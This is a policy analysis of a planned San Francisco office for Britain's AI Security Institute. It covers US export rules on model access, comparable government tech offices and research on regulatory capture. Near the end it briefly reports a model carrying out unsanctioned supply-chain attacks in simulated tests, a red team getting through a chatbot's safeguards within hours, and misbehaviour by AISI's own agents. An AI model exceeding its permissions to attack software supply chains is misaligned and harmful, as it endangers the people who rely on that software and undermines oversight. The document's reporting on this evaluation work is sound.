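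A criminal law also requires people working under a foreign government's direction to notify the attorney general. Its exemption for the staff of foreign officials again leaves out American citizens, though another exemption, for lawful commercial transactions, might cover an ordinary employee. None of these rules would have made the office impossible, and foreign consulates employ Americans all over the country. But the rules would have made the office slower to set up, and might have put off some researchers considering a short spell in government.

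### Why a British official would still be a foreign recipient

Export law would still have applied to testers who moved to San Francisco. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. If an Anthropic engineer gave such technology to a British official in San Francisco, the law would treat it as an export to Britain.

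A foreign person here means anyone who is not an American citizen, a permanent resident or a member of a few protected groups, such as refugees. A British civil servant on a government visa would therefore count as foreign, however long the posting lasted. The definition also includes foreign governments and their agencies. An American employee of AISI would not personally be a foreign person, but anything they received on AISI's behalf would probably count as released to the British government. Hiring Americans would have solved this problem only if they did not share what they learned with AISI, which would have defeated the purpose of the office.

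Consular immunity would not have helped either. It might have protected a British official from prosecution, but the duty to get a licence falls on the company that releases the technology, and the company's engineers could still have been prosecuted. Serious violations can bring prison sentences of up to 20 years.

The rule would usually have had little effect, because it applies only to controlled technology, and most technology can go to Britain without a licence. Before June 2026, AISI had tested dozens of models without any reported difficulty of this kind. Even during the ban, the department could have licensed Anthropic to share the models with AISI.

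It is also doubtful that prompting a model counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably doesn't, because the user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. The government's best reply may be that access allows distillation, which means training a copy of the model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But the regulations do not treat sharing a program in machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, access to a model should not count as a release merely because distillation is possible.

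Remote testing, which AISI already did from London, is the kind of access that the deemed export rule covers least clearly. The rule much more clearly covers a conversation in which an engineer explains how a controlled model works, because the regulations define a release to include spoken exchanges of technology. Frank technical conversation was supposed to be one of the main benefits of being in San Francisco, but in a period of tight controls, a developer's lawyers would probably have told staff to avoid it.

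### What people on the spot could have done

An office in San Francisco could not have overridden the White House. The clearest evidence is that Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access in June on the same evening as everyone else, although they knew the models and had their colleagues' trust. They worked inside the company and were at least as close to it as any British official in San Francisco could have been.

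The exemptions of 26 June followed the same logic. Tech Policy Press reported that Lutnick's letter covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Access therefore depended on the employer. A British citizen who worked for a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but one who worked for AISI presumably could not, since Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations.

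Early warning is a more promising benefit. Someone who met Anthropic's staff every week might have heard in August that Mythos 5.1 was going only to American organisations, and that the US government had a say in which ones. Ministers could then have started lobbying before the launch. If lobbying had taken about as long to succeed, AISI might have regained access a few weeks earlier.

AISI probably had some warning already, though. It has to agree the terms of a test with the developer in advance, so it would have noticed if a launch was approaching and nobody at Anthropic was answering its questions. A contact in San Francisco would have been most useful for explaining the silence, because AISI needed to know whether to press the company or the White House, and a wrong guess could have wasted weeks. In June, even an explanation would have helped little, because the ban seems to have come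 very soon after the warning about Fable 5.

The request also came from Washington, some 2,400 miles from San Francisco. The company employees who dealt with the National Cyber Director may well have worked in Washington too. Britain already had an embassy there if it wanted someone nearby to monitor the White House.

The case for working with American agencies is somewhat better. British testers working alongside CAISI's San Francisco staff might have combined two reviews into one. A joint test, like those of 2024, would have let American agencies see a model before AISI, or at the same time, without making AISI wait until after the launch. CAISI also stood to gain, because AISI has more overall capacity, according to Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

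But CAISI could not have granted AISI access against the wishes of the White House. Its parent department had imposed the June ban, and its good relationship with AISI did not win Britain an exemption. An office might have helped American officials design a better arrangement once they wanted one, but it would have been much less likely to persuade them to seek one.

An office might even have made things worse. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and could see foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A British government team a short walk from the developers could easily have attracted that suspicion. Other disputes between the two countries could have affected the office too. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might get earlier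 access if it regulated online speech less. Britain and the United States are close allies, so Washington would probably not have closed the office, but it could have delayed visas or told companies to limit their contact with the team.

Compulsory testing, which the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex called for after the FT's report, would not have solved the problem either. A British law could not have made Anthropic break an American export ban, so the company would probably have kept the model out of Britain until Washington lifted the ban.

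A paper described in a 2026 University of Surrey press release suggests that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This approach fits these events better because it would at least involve the government that can stop a developer from sharing a model. The American administration changed its policy on these models several times between June and October, so Britain would have reason to doubt any promise from it that was not legally binding.

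## Comparable government offices in technology hubs

Several governments have kept offices near California's technology companies for years, and their records give some idea of what AISI's office could have achieved. Staff at diplomatic offices talk to companies, arrange meetings, explain their government's policies, look for investors and report home. Technical offices test or buy companies' products, so they need engineers, scientists and access to the products.

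Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats, links the term "tech diplomacy" to the Bay Area, where foreign missions have used it since 2017 (Diplo, 2023). The planned office would have done some tech diplomacy, since DSIT wanted it to engage with developers and strengthen ties with the United States. But DSIT also promised a team of technical staff under a research director, which would have made it mainly a technical office of a foreign government.

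None of the five offices compared here has that combination. The three foreign ones are diplomatic, and the two technical ones are American.

| Office | Opened | Parent body | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit, Mountain View | 2015 | US Department of Defense | Buying commercial technology |
| Denmark's tech ambassador, Palo Alto | 2017 | Danish foreign ministry | Diplomacy |
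| British technology envoy, San Francisco | 2020 | British foreign ministry | Diplomacy and trade |
| EU Office in San Francisco | 2022 | EU Delegation in Washington | Diplomacy |
| CAISI's San Francisco office | 2024 | US Department of Commerce | Testing AI models |

### Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry

In 2017 Denmark became the first country to appoint an ambassador to technology companies. The foreign ministry chose Casper Klynge, a career diplomat, to build direct ties with firms such as Facebook, Apple and Google, according to Business Insider's *The world's first national technology ambassador is heading to Silicon Valley*. His job also included helping Denmark understand rapid changes in digital technology. At first, the ministry housed its diplomats in the Danish Chamber of Commerce's premises in Palo Alto, according to a researcher writing for the USC Center on Public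 Diplomacy.

Klynge could not always get access to technology companies, even though he was an ambassador and a short drive from their headquarters. In Mountain View Voice's *Denmark's ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018), he said that some companies were very difficult to get access to. A year later, Satariano reported in the New York Times that Klynge thought this might be his toughest foreign posting, although he had worked in Afghanistan and Kosovo. Denmark is a small market, though, and American companies have more reason to make time for Britain.

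The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador has published its own list of results for 2021 to 2023. The most concrete one, in *KPI 4*, is that Atom Computing, an American quantum computing company, set up its European offices in Copenhagen after meeting a Danish minister on a programme that the office had arranged, though it might have chosen Copenhagen anyway. *Democracy* also credits the office with policy proposals to the EU and a stronger transatlantic dialogue. None of these results involves a technology company accepting more responsibility towards society, which Klynge had said was the point of the job.

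Denmark's tech ambassador no longer lives in California. The ministry announced in *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement*, published by the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, that Klynge's successor would move to Copenhagen on 1 August, apparently in 2023. It wanted the ambassador to spend more time on Brussels, Asia and other places where governments were making technology policy. The ambassador added that relations with the big American companies were mature enough for the team in Silicon Valley to handle the daily work.

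A ministry would describe any retreat favourably, but Denmark did keep its team in Silicon Valley. The *Organisation chart* of the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador still listed Silicon Valley as one of two locations in February 2026. The office's *Team* lists a mixture of diplomats, technology experts, entrepreneurs, security professionals and students, but does not give the number who work in California. If the ambassador's explanation is right, a local presence matters most while a government is still making itself known. AISI was at that stage in 2024, but by 2026 it had established itself while working from London.

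### The European Union's office

The EU opened its San Francisco office on 1 September 2022. The office was under the authority of the EU Delegation in Washington, according to *EU opens new Office in San Francisco to reinforce its Digital Diplomacy*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Its job was to promote European standards, technologies and digital regulation, and to work with American officials and companies. It initially shared premises with the Irish consulate, according to Silicon Republic, which shows that a small government team can start work in the city without its own building.

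The EU staffed the office with people who knew its laws very well, and neither the first head nor his deputy was there to test models. The head, Gerard de Graaf, had been responsible for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulate online platforms (EEAS, *Gerard de Graaf*, 2022). His deputy, Joanna Smolinska, had spent 15 years at the European Commission and works on AI policy and online content moderation (INSEAD, *Joanna Smolinska*).

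The EU Office in San Francisco was still active in May 2026, when it marked Europe Day with five days of events alongside the member states' representatives. There seems to be no independent evaluation of whether the office has changed anything companies do.

AISI was testing Anthropic's Mythos models months before the EU's cyber security agency was, even though by 2026 the EU had had an office in San Francisco for more than three years and AISI had none there. This is only a rough test of whether a diplomatic office helps a government get early access to AI models, because the EU had other disadvantages. It regulates these companies, and its agency did not have AISI's record of testing frontier models. Getting models for testers may also never have been part of the EU office's job. Still, AISI's technical reputation seems to have helped it more than a local office helped the EU.

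### Britain's technology envoy

Britain had a senior official near the AI developers in San Francisco before it had an AI safety institute. Joe White was the British technology envoy to the United States from 2020 to 2024, according to the UK government's *Joe White MBE*. He also headed the San Francisco consulate. The UK government's *Joe White appointed HM Consul-General, San Francisco, and Technology Envoy* describes this as the first time the foreign ministry had combined the two jobs. White had spent 20 years in the technology industry, most recently as a venture capital investor, so company founders probably found him easy to talk to.

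Much of the consulate's work was commercial. The UK government's *US Technology Webinar Series* describes the consulate's technology officer, Tim Roper, as responsible for trade and investment between the American west coast and British technology firms. The official profile of the *British Consul General in San Francisco* says that people in such posts typically handle consular, visa and trade work. Little is public about the consulate's science staff, and the government does not appear to have published an evaluation of the envoy's work.

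White was in post by the spring of 2024, when most of the major developers were reportedly still not giving AISI early access. Having a well-connected representative in San Francisco had therefore not been enough to secure it. Nobody has said whether AISI asked White for help, and access might have been worse without him. But the government already had someone to make introductions, so any improvement from the planned office would have had to come from its technical staff.

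### CAISI in San Francisco

CAISI's San Francisco office is the closest match for the work AISI planned to do in the city. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, lists CAISI's locations as downtown San Francisco and Washington. It describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the American government for testing and research on frontier AI. Companies take part voluntarily, as they do with AISI. President Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, including national security evaluations and studies of foreign competitors. CAISI also measures how secure AI systems are and develops voluntary standards.

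NIST's job adverts give some indication of how its San Francisco office developed. In mid-2024 NIST advertised for someone there to lead partnerships and communications (*Supervisory Management and Program Analyst*). In January 2025 it sought a manager for AI evaluations, based in either San Francisco or Washington (*Supervisory IT Specialist (AI)*, 2025). A year later it advertised for a scientist to study AI systems in real-world use (*AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems*, 2026). The adverts don't show the full staff, but they suggest that the office needed people for outreach as well as research. AISI would probably have needed both too, and in a team of ten, each person doing outreach would have meant one fewer tester.

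CAISI's terms of employment might have suited AISI too. In 2026, NIST advertised for someone to test biological AI models. The recruit had to declare financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards, and NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years. Short appointments appeal to people who would not make a career in government. Financial disclosure gives some protection against conflicts of interest, but not against the subtler influence that researchers call capture.

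The joint tests with AISI in 2024 are the clearest documented results of CAISI's work with developers, but NIST does not appear to have published how much its San Francisco staff contributed. Staff in Washington might have done the same work just as well. No audit of the office seems to exist, and its headcount is not public.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. By July 2026, CyberScoop had reported on its *CAISI* page that a director was out after three months. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reports the appointment of Fall, a former Energy Department official who had spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE. A British team that relied on friendly relations with CAISI's managers would have had to keep rebuilding them.

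CAISI's official duties could have caused friction too. A copy of its NIST page kept by Longterm Wiki includes the duty to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. CAISI might have become more careful about what it shared with its British colleagues nearby once Parliament was debating new powers over AI companies, although scientists can work well together while their governments disagree.

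### The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) finds commercial technology for the American armed forces. It is a domestic office and its purpose is not AI safety, but the evidence about its results is the best of the five offices because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined them. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, announced DIU in April 2015 and put it in Mountain View because he thought it vital to be in the heart of Silicon Valley.

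The first year went badly. MIT Technology Review's *The Pentagon’s Innovation Experiment* (2016) describes promising meetings with two Californian companies, the drone maker Shield AI and the security firm Bromium, after which nothing happened. Silicon Valley companies expected a meeting to end with a deal, or at least a decision on whether one was possible, but Pentagon meetings led to more meetings, and perhaps to a research contract in 18 months. DIU's director was three layers below Carter, and the official directly above the director did not know what to do with the unit and had little authority to help. Isaac Taylor, who pitched products to DIU while at Google, told Carter's office that DIU was "failing slowly", which made companies less and less willing to give it their time.

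Defense One's *Pentagon Shakes Up Silicon Valley Outreach* (2016) reports that Congress also used the 2017 defence bill to criticise the Pentagon for reaching out to companies without doing enough about the barriers that kept them away, such as slow contracting. Two House committees voted to remove DIU's budget for the following year.

In May 2016 Carter relaunched the unit in the same town. He replaced the director with a team of four, including Taylor, who had insisted on control of their budget and the power to hire and fire. According to Air Force Reserve Command's *Carter Announces Version 2.0 of Defense Innovation Unit Experimental* (2016), the team would report directly to Carter, who said he had requested $30 million for the work. A contracts specialist at the unit then noticed that a new law let it pay for prototypes without following most procurement rules. By October the unit had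 signed 12 contracts worth $36.3 million, taking 59 days on average from proposal to signature. Shield AI and Bromium pitched again and succeeded.

DIU was in Mountain View before and after the relaunch, so its location can't explain the improvement. The new leaders, reporting line and contracting method were all introduced within months of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But the office's first year shows that an office in the right place can achieve very little if its staff cannot commit their organisation to anything.

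Agreeing the terms of a test would have been AISI's equivalent of signing a contract. If the San Francisco team had needed London's approval for that, the office could easily have had the problem DIU had in its first year, when friendly meetings led to nothing.

DIU's later record is respectable but uneven. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) counted 450 prototype awards between the 2016 and 2023 financial years. DIU reported that 51% of completed prototypes had gone into production, but this covers only projects with at least one finished prototype. Of all 450 awards, 62, or about 14%, had led to production, though many of the others were presumably still in progress. Defense Daily reported that DIU made a record number of awards in 2023, but that only 10 products moved on to military users, down from 17 the year before.

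The speed of the relaunch did not last either. GAO found that 85% of awards missed DIU's 90-day target, with an average of about 172 days. That is nearly three times as long as the first 12 contracts took. DIU kept the target but told the auditors it was more an ideal than something it could achieve soon.

The auditors did find signs that being close to industry helped. The military partner on one project, which used AI to detect disruption to satellite navigation, said it would have struggled to choose a supplier without DIU's knowledge of such a fast-changing industry. Company representatives also valued regular contact with DIU's staff. GAO looked closely at only six projects, generally expensive ones, so these examples may be unusually good. They still support the claim that specialists who follow an industry closely learn things a distant department misses.

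By 2023 DIU thought that many of its remaining problems lay inside the Pentagon, which was bad at buying successful prototypes in large numbers. In 2024 DIU sent some of its staff to work in military commands, closer to the people who would use the technology. AISI's lack of power over developers is likewise a problem that more staff in San Francisco would not have solved.

DIU also showed that a government office in Silicon Valley can recruit very good people. Taylor had been head of operations at Google X, the company's experimental laboratory, and two of the other leaders had started and sold a security company. This is encouraging for AISI's original plan, but DIU could appeal to Americans' sense of duty in a way that a foreign government could not. Three of its four leaders had already served in the military or the White House, and it had its own reserve unit for technology workers who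 were part-time soldiers.

### DIU's position in 2026

DIU has become much larger and more permanent. It and its components had $983 million in funding in the 2024 financial year, more than five times the previous year's amount. In January 2026 the Pentagon made it a "field activity", a lasting organisation that serves several branches of the armed forces (DIU's *Defense Innovation Unit Announces New Director, Designation as Defense Field Activity* (2026)). DIU had about 40 employees in late 2016. The job site Built In lists 292 in its profile *Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)*, though such profiles are not very reliable.

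DIU still has its headquarters in Silicon Valley, but it soon decided that it needed more than one hub. It also lists offices in Boston, Austin, Chicago and the Pentagon, and its *Where We Work* adds smaller "OnRamp Hubs" in eight states. AISI would have had less need to spread out, because a few companies build most of the models it wants to test.

GAO's main criticism was that DIU could not tell whether it was making progress, because it had not set measurable goals for its latest strategy. All six of GAO's recommendations were still open in December 2025. The new director, Owen West, promised to publish scorecards online, covering measures such as the speed of contracting (DefenseScoop, *DIU aims to reduce the military's 'cost per kill'*, 2026). Vincent reported in October that West was leaving temporarily to run a drone programme, with his deputy Travis Metz as acting director (*Travis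 Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, 2026). The Pentagon's inspector general has begun a wider audit of whether prototype deals of the kind DIU uses lead to production (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Audit of Prototype Other Transactions and the Use of Follow-On Production*, 2025).

DIU spent ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars without clear goals, so a small AISI office might have lacked them too. Without published targets, officials could have counted meetings and events as evidence of success, as the diplomatic offices tend to do.

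### How far the comparison goes

Five offices are too few to support a general rule, and they had very different things to offer. DIU could pay companies, the EU could explain laws that companies had to obey, and CAISI represented the developers' own government. AISI could offer a good technical test, which a developer might value but could do without. DIU had little to offer except conversation in its first year, so its failures then are more relevant to AISI than its successes after 2016, which probably overstate what AISI could have achieved.

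Most of the evidence also comes from the offices themselves. Even GAO relied on DIU's own figures for how many prototypes reached production. All five offices opened and lasted at least a few years, so they are an unusually successful group. Plans that governments quietly dropped, as Britain probably did with AISI's office, rarely leave much of a record.

CAISI could provide the most useful missing evidence, because it tests models for a government and has staff in both San Francisco and Washington. NIST could compare how long each team waits for access to models, how quickly developers answer its questions and how many weaknesses they fix. The two teams may do different work, which would make the comparison less reliable, but it would still be closer to AISI's situation than anything in the Danish, European or Pentagon records.

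## Studies of officials placed close to the firms they examine

A team in San Francisco would have lived among the people whose models it tested, and some of its members would probably have wanted jobs at the same companies later. Economists and lawyers have studied officials in that position, mostly in American banking and securities regulation. Officials who work near the firms seem to learn more and supervise better, but they can also come to share their views.

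### How an official comes to favour a firm

Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the interests of the industry it should be examining. In the classic account, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise much more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake.

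The legal scholar James Kwak's chapter *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) starts from a stricter definition of capture by the book's editors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. Under their definition, an industry must deliberately and repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This is hard to prove. For example, American regulators loosened the rules for banks before the 2008 crisis, but many sincerely believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper.

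Traditional theories of regulatory capture rely on self-interest. An official may go easy on a company that could offer a better-paid job, or an agency may depend on the industry for its budget. Capture can also happen through information, because an agency that gets its facts from a company may be unable to check them. For AISI, another pressure is the fear of losing access, because a tester who needs a company's next model has a reason not to embarrass the company over its current one.

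Kwak's cultural capture needs none of these incentives. It works through shared outlook, status and social ties, and the official may never notice it. Kwak describes three mechanisms and supports each with experiments from psychology and economics:

- **Identity.** People trust members of their own group more, even when chance created the group. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than they trusted other trainees.
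- **Status.** People defer to those they look up to, including on subjects where the status is irrelevant. In one bargaining game, players with a "star" label from a trivia quiz received better offers, although the researchers had in effect handed out the labels at random.
- **Relationships.** People care about the opinion of those they see often. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues stood behind them and could watch, but only if they shared enough shifts.

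These experiments involve small sums and simple tasks, so their findings, such as those on cashiers' speed, may not apply to judgements about a dangerous model. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. But he expects it to matter most where the issues are complex and the agency has little capacity to study them, because people who can't settle a question on the evidence rely on those they trust. Many questions in AI safety are hard to settle on the evidence, though AISI has far more technical capacity than most agencies.

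One of Kwak's anecdotes shows how physical closeness can affect identity. American bank regulators station staff inside the largest banks. In 2010, a team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited one of these banks. An executive mistook a resident regulator for a visitor, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

### Evidence that nearby supervisors do better

The best evidence in favour of closeness comes from *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, in which Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied what banks did after a US bank regulator closed the field offices that had been supervising them. They compared these banks with similar ones in the same place at the same time, so that a local recession would affect both groups. After a closure, the banks paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their own capital and lent more, all of which raised their risk of failure.

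Distance seems to be part of the explanation. The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between a bank and its supervisor, according to the researchers' summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017). They think more distant supervisors find it harder to collect "soft" information, which doesn't appear in a bank's accounts. For example, a supervisor might learn from a visit that a bank's managers no longer listen to their risk officer.

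The study also provides evidence about capture, because it measured the net effect of closing local supervisors' offices. If the supervisors had been badly captured, the closures should have made the banks safer, or at least no riskier. The banks became riskier, so any favours the supervisors did for them must have mattered less than the risks they prevented.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage found much the same pattern in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. During the 2008–09 financial crisis, banks that had lost their local office suffered larger loan losses and failed more often. Nearby supervisors had made banks recognise likely losses sooner, restricted large cash payouts, and given advice that raised the banks' returns relative to their risk.

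Both studies compare banks before and after the regulator closed an office, which is better than comparing near banks with far ones. Their results would still be misleading if the regulator tended to close offices where it expected little trouble, or if a closure disrupted supervision for a year or two while new staff learned about the banks. That disruption could make distance look more harmful than it is in the long run.

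In *Do the SEC’s Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?* (2011), Kedia and Rajgopal studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They report that companies were less likely to have to restate their accounts, a common sign of earlier misreporting, if they were closer to the SEC or in areas where it had been more active. The SEC was also more likely to investigate companies near its offices, which makes sense for an agency with a limited budget. They conclude that regulation is "most effective when it is local".

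This evidence is less convincing than the bank studies because companies choose where to have their headquarters, and those near an SEC office may differ from the rest in ways that affect their accounting. One point in favour of the restatement finding is that nearby companies had fewer restatements, even though closer SEC scrutiny should catch more errors and force more restatements.

### The New York Fed and its examiners

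In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had done so badly before the financial crisis. The New York Fed supervised some of the world's largest banks, and many of its examiners worked inside them. Beim had free access to the organisation and wrote a 27-page report, which became widely known five years later when journalists reported on an examiner's secret recordings.

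According to Common Dreams (2014), some staff thought that supervisors "paid excessive deference to banks" and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One supervisor called what he had seen "regulatory capture". Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors. Managers wanted consensus and put findings through layers of vetting, which watered them down.

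Beim was describing one organisation after a disaster, when people were looking for someone to blame, and he had no similar organisation with more distant examiners to compare it with. Much of what he found also had little to do with location, since the managers who diluted findings could have done so from any city. Keeping AISI's testers in London therefore does not guarantee frank reports, especially if senior officials worry that a harsh one could harm the next agreement with a developer.

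Still, the New York Fed is probably a better guide to the planned office than the field offices are. Field offices mostly supervise small banks, whose managers are unlikely to impress a government examiner. The New York Fed dealt with a few rich and famous firms that employed some of the cleverest people in the field. Kwak notes that, at the height of its prestige, finance was recruiting 40% of the Princeton seniors who went straight into work. A San Francisco team would have dealt with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have at least as much prestige among AI researchers as Goldman Sachs had among bank examiners.

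### Future jobs

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it oversees. Kwak cites figures showing that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. The usual worry is that officials do favours for companies that might hire them. Kwak adds that the revolving door affects even officials who never intend to leave, because their old colleagues now represent the companies.

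Studies of whether officials favour their future employers have produced mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015), which followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers, found something close to the opposite. Those who left for law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher while in government, apparently because winning hard cases showed their skill. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of softer enforcement.

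A researcher at AISI may be more like the SEC lawyer than the patent examiner. Breaking a model's safeguards is a good way to impress the company that built them, and its security team would want to hire whoever found the most serious flaw. The incentive is weaker when the company can't easily fix what the researcher finds, such as when there is evidence that a model is too dangerous to release. The company might be less welcoming to a tester who publicly argued that.

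### What carries over to AISI

The bank supervisors had legal powers behind them. Gopalan and colleagues describe a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which a central regulator with authority over firms delegates monitoring to local staff. AISI has no such authority and does not punish firms, so some of the benefits in these studies would not have carried over to its San Francisco office. Companies near an SEC office, for example, may behave better because they have seen their neighbours punished.

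Collecting soft information and giving advice don't require legal powers, and they make up much of AISI's existing work. These are the benefits a local office could plausibly have increased, although AISI does a good deal of both from London.

AISI's lack of powers also changes what capture would look like. It could tone down a finding, send it to the developer without ever publishing it, or stop asking questions that developers dislike. Its advice to ministers could become too reassuring. These changes would leave little evidence, and the testers might believe they were being fair.

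Suppose, as a made-up example, that AISI's London team finds 60% of the serious weaknesses in a model and reports 95% of those frankly. Ministers then hear about 57% of the weaknesses. If a San Francisco team found 70%, it could soften almost a fifth of its findings and ministers would still hear about the same share. The example may make a local office look safer than it is, because it counts all weaknesses equally. A friendly tester is probably most tempted to soften the findings that would delay a launch, and these may matter more than all the others together.

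Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, used "cognitive capture" to describe regulators' tendency to solve problems with a bank instead of enforcing the rules. AISI has no rules to enforce and its job is to solve problems with developers, so working with them is not in itself a warning sign, though it would look like capture by Turner's standard. AISI's About page mentions "close collaborations with AI companies" that let it support their safety decisions. These collaborations would become a warning sign if AISI stopped telling other people what it had found.

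Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about regulatory capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and seven mentioned cultural capture through status. These are opinions about a whole field, not measurements of any agency, but they suggest that a narrower agenda is a more likely problem than a falsified result. The researchers recommend, among other remedies, more technical expertise inside government. AISI provides such expertise, and an agency that can run its own tests relies much less on companies' claims.

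### Staff who move between AISI and developers

AISI has always recruited from the companies it tests. According to the advert for its misuse red team, the team includes former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and may collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Irving came from Google DeepMind.

The government appointed Henry de Zoete as director in August 2026. He had advised the government on AI and helped to set up AISI, and before that he founded a company that went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2018, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was running Y Combinator at the time. This connection shows that a London official can belong to San Francisco's social networks without having an office there. Hundreds of founders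 have the same connection, and it is not evidence of favouritism.

Less is known about how many staff have left AISI for developers, a figure it does not appear to publish. Those who call their time there a "tour of duty" presumably expect to return to industry or research.

The best-documented departure is that of Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who did not go to a developer. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was moving back to the Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit there to research alignment. He planned to keep advising AISI. His departure may be the strongest single argument for the planned office. He called AISI his favourite job to date and left largely because of its location, so AISI might have kept him if it had had a San Francisco branch.

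When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he cared about was best done by AI developers. He later called this "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks that safety teams in companies consider a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of cultural preferences and "a dose of groupthink".

This is close to what Kwak would predict, though Irving was a company employee rather than an official, and he was explaining a change of mind that suited his new career. If he is right, the danger is that a San Francisco team would adopt the local view of which research is worth doing, even without any pressure. Irving's case is also somewhat reassuring about recruits from industry, since his views changed after about two years in a different place. Former DeepMind staff who work in London among civil servants and intelligence officers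 hear other opinions every day, and they would have heard fewer in San Francisco.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

The most detailed public rules cover one person, Ian Hogarth, who had invested in several AI companies before he became AISI's chair. DSIT published the terms in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). Hogarth agreed not to hold investments directly related to AISI's work, and sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, a fourth company within AISI's scope. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the rules did not require him to.

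The sale price was the value in June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, so he could not profit from changes in the companies' value while he was in office. The condition was strict, given how much Anthropic's value rose. He also promised to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and to keep what he learned at AISI from his other businesses. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but took no part in its decisions to buy or sell companies within AISI's scope.

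AISI does not seem to have published equivalent rules for its other staff. Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and those who leave may need permission to take a new job, sometimes with a waiting period or a ban on lobbying. AISI's job adverts cover nationality rules and security vetting at length but do not mention shares in AI companies. A researcher who joins from an AI developer may keep shares in it worth far more than an AISI salary. AISI may well forbid such a researcher from testing that company's models, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

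In a related case in 2026, Matt Clifford, who had written the government's AI strategy, took a job at Anthropic while chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to the AI minister. She asked what assessment the government had made and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

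The government had assessed the conflict and approved controls, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic, an ARIA supplier, said that Clifford could not see ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. But he resigned as chair within days of Parliament taking up the matter. Clifford was not on AISI's staff, and nobody has shown that he misused anything he knew. Still, the controls failed to reassure people even though ARIA's chair was in the same country as the MPs asking about him. An office 5,000 miles away, whose staff socialised with developers' employees, would have needed stricter and much more public rules.

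### Signs of independence and of caution

AISI knows that it has to manage this tension. In June 2026 it advertised for a new director (*Director AISI*) who could engage with developers, "securing cooperation while maintaining independence and public trust". In a companion advert, *Chief Research Officer*, it sought someone who could build trust with frontier developers and still show the independence that a public institution requires. That post paid £230,000 to £240,000, far above the maximum for ordinary researchers, which should make its holder a little less dependent on a future job in industry.

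The strongest evidence that AISI does not mute its findings is what it has published about named models. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. AISI had strong reason to be tactful that month, because it depended on OpenAI for early access and had just missed out on Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In May, its red team told a New York Times reporter that it had got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to the article that The Star carried.

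AISI also published an incident report about its own agents' misbehaviour. An organisation that reports its own failures is probably not hiding other organisations' failures, though it may find some easier to discuss than others.

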